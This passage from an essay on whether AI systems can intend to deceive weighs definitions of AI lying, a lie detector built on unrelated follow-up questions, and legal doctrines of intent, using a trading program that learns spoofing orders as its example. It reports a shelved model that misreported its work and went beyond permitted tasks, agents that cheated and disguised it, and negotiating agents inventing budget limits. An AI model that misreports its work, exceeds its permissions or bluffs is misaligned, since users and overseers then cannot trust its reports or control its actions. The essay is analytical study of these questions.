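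Ward and colleagues object that it isn't clear what acting "as if" means. Suppose a recommender that is still trying out actions at random happens to send a user a misleading alert that keeps him watching. On a loose reading, it acted as if it were pursuing the incentive, because a system that was pursuing it might have sent the same alert, but it misled him by accident. On a stricter reading, the phrase covers only systems that mislead people reliably and because misleading them works. But on a functional account, this is most of what intending to mislead consists of, so "as if" barely distinguishes these systems from ones that intend to mislead.

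Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition without intent would include harmful things a system does while exploring, and they offer a narrower definition of intent. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that they aren't making claims about the system's mind or moral status, and admit that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent.

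In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) define lying without reference to intention, which they say in a footnote "is not clearly defined for LLMs". They count a model's wrong answer as a lie if the model "knows" the right one, meaning that it gives the right answer when asked normally. GPT-3.5 normally says that the capital of Spain is Madrid, so its answer counts as a lie if it says "Berlin" after being told to lie. If a model names the wrong capital however it is asked, its answer is a mistake rather than a lie.

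This definition is easy to apply, and Pacchiardi and colleagues used it to build a lie detector. After a suspected lie, they asked the language model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions, some of them nonsense, then used a simple statistical model to estimate from the answers whether the language model had just lied. They trained the detector on lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction. It also worked on other models, and on lies that models told without instruction while playing roles such as a salesperson, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand.

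But the definition counts some answers as lies even though they deceive nobody. A user who types "lie when answering" isn't deceived by the answer "Berlin". The definition also misses deception by true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real recent plane crashes because they don't want you to board a plane. Similarly, an agent could read on a status page that a ward's phone line was busy at four, then write "the ward's line was busy at four" to mislead the dispatcher into thinking it had called.

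To catch this, an investigator has to find out what the message was for, and Ward's behavioural test is one way to do that. If the agent drops the remark about the busy line once it is certain that the dispatcher won't ask again, it was probably using the remark to stop her asking.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Moon (2026) used similar wording in the headline *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Gangwar (2026) went further in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra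 because it lied, cheated*, writing that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was more careful, saying the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

In *Why Computers Can't Act*, Baker argued that machines can't form intentions and so can't act. If she was right and lying requires an intention to deceive, then Gangwar's headline is false, but Jain's statement can still be true.

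The published facts don't show which description is right. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did not always report its actions accurately and did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. Under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, a false report would be a lie if the model gave the correct account when asked neutrally. Under the usual definition of deception, we would also need to know whether the model was trying to make someone believe the false report.

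Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks. One possible explanation is that training that rewards finished work can also reward reports of it. That would give the model an incentive to misreport, though it might not act on it. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause.

OpenAI didn't need to settle whether the model lied before shelving it, because users can't rely on an agent that misreports its work, whatever the reason. Whether it lied matters more for repairing the model. If it loses track of what it has done, an automatic log it can consult might solve the problem. If it misreports to avoid objections, it may look for a way around the log, much as the agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for ways to make their cheating seem legitimate.

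### Rosa's orders

Lawyers have had to be more exact about intention because it can affect how severely a court treats someone. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, grades states of mind as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Purpose is roughly what other lawyers call *direct intent*. Knowledge includes *oblique* or *indirect intent*, which covers side effects that someone doesn't aim for but is almost certain will happen.

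Suppose a trader called Rosa wants to sell 10,000 shares, which are trading at £10.00. Her firm places orders to buy a much larger number at £9.99. Other traders take this as a sign of demand and raise their offers to £10.05. The firm sells its shares for £500 more than it would have got before, and cancels the orders to buy. The other traders have been misled, but Rosa's state of mind could be any of these:

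- She placed the orders so that other traders would believe in the demand and offer more. This is direct intent.
- She was testing the firm's connection to the exchange with orders that she meant to cancel. She was almost certain that other traders would take them seriously, but her test would have gone just as well if they hadn't. This is oblique intent.
- She put a learning program in charge of the sale and rewarded it for profit. It had sometimes placed and cancelled large orders in trials, and she knew it might do so in the real market, but she ran it anyway without a good reason for taking the risk. This is recklessness.
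- She never ran any trials, so she didn't know about a risk that a careful trader would have discovered. This is negligence.

Whether liability requires intent, and what counts as intent, depends on the place and the kind of law. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. In civil injury cases, American courts can find intent if the defendant was substantially certain that the harm would follow. Under this test, a court could find that Bob intended to destroy Alice's car when he burned down his garage, although he didn't intend to under Ward and colleagues' definition, which covers only direct intent.

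If Rosa's program would stop placing the false orders once the price was sure to reach £10.05 anyway, then by Ward's test it intended to raise the price. But it may not have intended to mislead anyone. The orders raise the price by misleading other traders, but the program's model of the market might contain only orders and prices, with nothing that represents what those traders believe. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Hal Ashton under which a system can intend a result only if it foresees the result and can observe it. Such a program could do neither with a trader's false belief. A human trader who used the same trick could hardly claim not to know that other people were involved.

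### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think courts can deal with most such cases without deciding whether programs have minds. They argue that courts use intent to decide which agreements bind people, to allocate blame and to identify conduct that needs closer scrutiny, and that legal intent has never simply described a person's state of mind. Courts usually infer it from what people do, and sometimes they impute it, which means treating someone as having an intention whether or not that person had it.

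In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer could reasonably conclude from his words and conduct that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew.

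American statutes already allow "electronic agents" to form contracts without anyone reviewing the transaction. If the routing program agrees with the hospital's program to pay £200 for every late delivery, the delivery firm can't escape the charge by arguing that nobody there intended to offer it, because the firm put the program in a position to make such agreements. Gervais and Nay compare this with ordinary agency law, in which an employer who gives an employee wide discretion bears the risk of how the employee uses it. They mention Searle's view that a computer's intentionality is only derived, and reply that the law has never required intent to be original.

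They therefore separate questions of status, attribution and governance. Status concerns whether a program is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns whose conduct the program's behaviour counts as, and whether to treat it as intentional. Governance concerns rules, insurance and compensation. A court can attribute the trading program's orders to Rosa's firm without giving the program any status.

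Gervais and Nay suggest that courts weigh five factors in deciding whether to treat a program's conduct as intentional: how independently it acts, how persistently it pursues an objective, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and how risky its setting is. Some of these factors have little to do with intention in the philosophical sense. A program doesn't intend an outcome more because its workings are obscure or because children use it. Such factors are reasons for holding somebody accountable, which fits Gervais and Nay's view of what legal intent is for.

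Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a small web service while files, permissions and settings kept failing, and it never switched to a different objective in fifty trials. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times, and the agents regularly invented budget limits and costs that weren't in their instructions. Another AI agent, Claude Code, designed, ran and first evaluated both experiments with little human direction, so the exact figures need independent checking. But Gervais and Nay draw only a modest conclusion from the invented budgets, that firms can now be expected to know that negotiating agents may bluff.

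Their main example of a court taking this approach is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerns the death of a fourteen-year-old who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The plaintiff claimed that the company had released a product whose foreseeable behaviour put vulnerable users at risk, not that the chatbot intended harm. At an early stage, the court looked at the design and the foreseeable risks, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

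### When nobody saw it coming

*Garcia* depends on what the company could have foreseen. Suppose Rosa tests her trading program carefully, it never places a false order, and outside reviewers find nothing wrong. Six months later the market changes, and the program learns, while trading, to place false orders. Nobody intended to mislead other traders, knew that the program would do it, or ignored a warning.

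*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) says one could impute an intention to an AI system from its designers, the purpose of the product, its user or its foreseeable effects. None of these helps much here, because the designers and Rosa aimed at profit by honest trading, which was also the product's purpose, and the false orders weren't foreseeable. The paper accepts that intention becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designers.

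Gervais and Nay recommend that criminal courts look at the decision to deploy a system, since developers and deployers know such systems can behave unpredictably. But knowing that something might go wrong is different from consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If knowing about general unpredictability were enough, using almost any learning program would be reckless, which they don't claim. Rosa has probably committed no crime. Gervais and Nay also refuse to find the program guilty in her place, because a program can't be blamed or punished in a morally meaningful way. They accept that criminal law will sometimes have no answer, and would rely more on civil liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

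Those remedies could repay the traders who lost money. Keepers of wild animals already have to pay for the harm the animals do, even if they took every care, and legislators could make the same rule for trading programs. Laws that require intent, such as American law on market manipulation, are harder to apply. When courts attribute an intention to a company, they can normally draw on its employees' states of mind, but no employee of Rosa's firm had the relevant state of mind.

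A court could then decide that nobody manipulated the market or, as Gervais and Nay's approach allows in civil cases, treat the program's aim as the firm's intention. To do the latter, it would have to decide what the program was trying to bring about, though not whether the program has a mind. If the program had no way of representing other traders' beliefs, the court might find that it aimed to raise the price but not to mislead anyone. Legislators can avoid this difficulty by dropping the requirement of intent, although Carroll and colleagues note that this isn't straightforward, particularly in criminal law.

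### Excuses for makers and harms without an answer

Some writers worry that talk of a program's intentions will let its makers escape blame. Helen Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" among several barriers to accountability, along with the large number of people who work on any complex system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains why blaming the computer is so tempting. The computer is often the nearest cause of the harm, and if people also think it has intentions, it appears to be at fault. Anyone who assumes that only one party can be responsible then sees no reason to investigate the people involved.

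Rosa's firm could exploit this by saying "the program decided to mislead the market" instead of "we rewarded the program for profit and set no limit on cancelled orders", though both could describe the same events. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn suggested making systems seem less like agents, for example by letting people work on files directly instead of through an apparent assistant. This would reduce the temptation to blame the program, but it is harder to do with a language agent because people direct it by talking to it.

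The opposite worry is that if programs have no intentions, nobody will be held responsible for some harms. Chiappetta and Mahari call this an attribution failure. The developers may lack the required state of mind, the users may be too far from the decision, and the program can't bear legal duties. Gervais and Nay add that if a program's behaviour has no legal significance of its own, each person involved can use the program's independence as an excuse.

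Both worries depend partly on the assumption that whoever intends a harm is the one who should answer for it, which is often false. If the driver of van 12 deliberately rams another car at work, he is responsible, and his employer may have to pay as well. A dog may chase a cyclist deliberately, but courts deal with its owner. John Ladd, another writer on computers and responsibility, pointed out that one person's responsibility doesn't rule out anyone else's. So Carroll and colleagues can consistently speak of a system's intent while insisting that its designers remain responsible for making it safe.

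Some worry about excuses remains, because another person's free choice can reduce one's own responsibility. If Rosa lends her neighbour a ladder and he uses it for a burglary she had no reason to expect, we blame him and not her. A firm could argue that its program made a similar choice. Gervais and Nay would answer that the more freedom a firm gives a program, the more risk the firm should bear. This seems right, for reasons that don't depend on whether the program has intentions: the firm chose the program's objective, profits from its work and is better placed than the program's victims to test it.

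The gaps are also less worrying where money is concerned, because insurance can compensate the traders even if nobody was at fault. But the traders may want someone to blame, and in the case where Rosa tested the program carefully, there may be no one who deserves it. Saying that the program had intentions wouldn't give them what they want unless the program could also deserve blame.

### Desert and moral standing

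A functional definition can help establish what a program was trying to bring about, whether a harm was its aim or a side effect, and how it is likely to respond if someone gets in its way. A regulator needs these facts to decide what to restrict, but the facts don't show whether the program deserves punishment.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished causing something from having the capacity for responsibility. That capacity involves understanding what the relevant rules require, reasoning about what to do in light of them, and controlling one's conduct accordingly. A two-year-old may be determined to take another child's toy, and plan how to get it, without having much of this capacity. Similarly, the trading program could meet every functional condition for intending to raise the price without understanding that false orders are wrong. Even if computers can have their own reasons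 for acting, as Powers thinks and Johnson denies, someone would still have to show that a program with such reasons can understand why it shouldn't act on them.

Moral standing is another separate question. Something has moral standing if people can wrong it, and not just its owner. If Rosa's firm deleted the trading program, that would prevent more false orders, but a program that intended to go on trading would lose the chance. Whether that is bad for the program presumably depends on whether anything matters to it, and planning around an outcome doesn't show that anything does. Planning isn't required for moral standing either, since people can wrong a newborn baby, who makes no plans.
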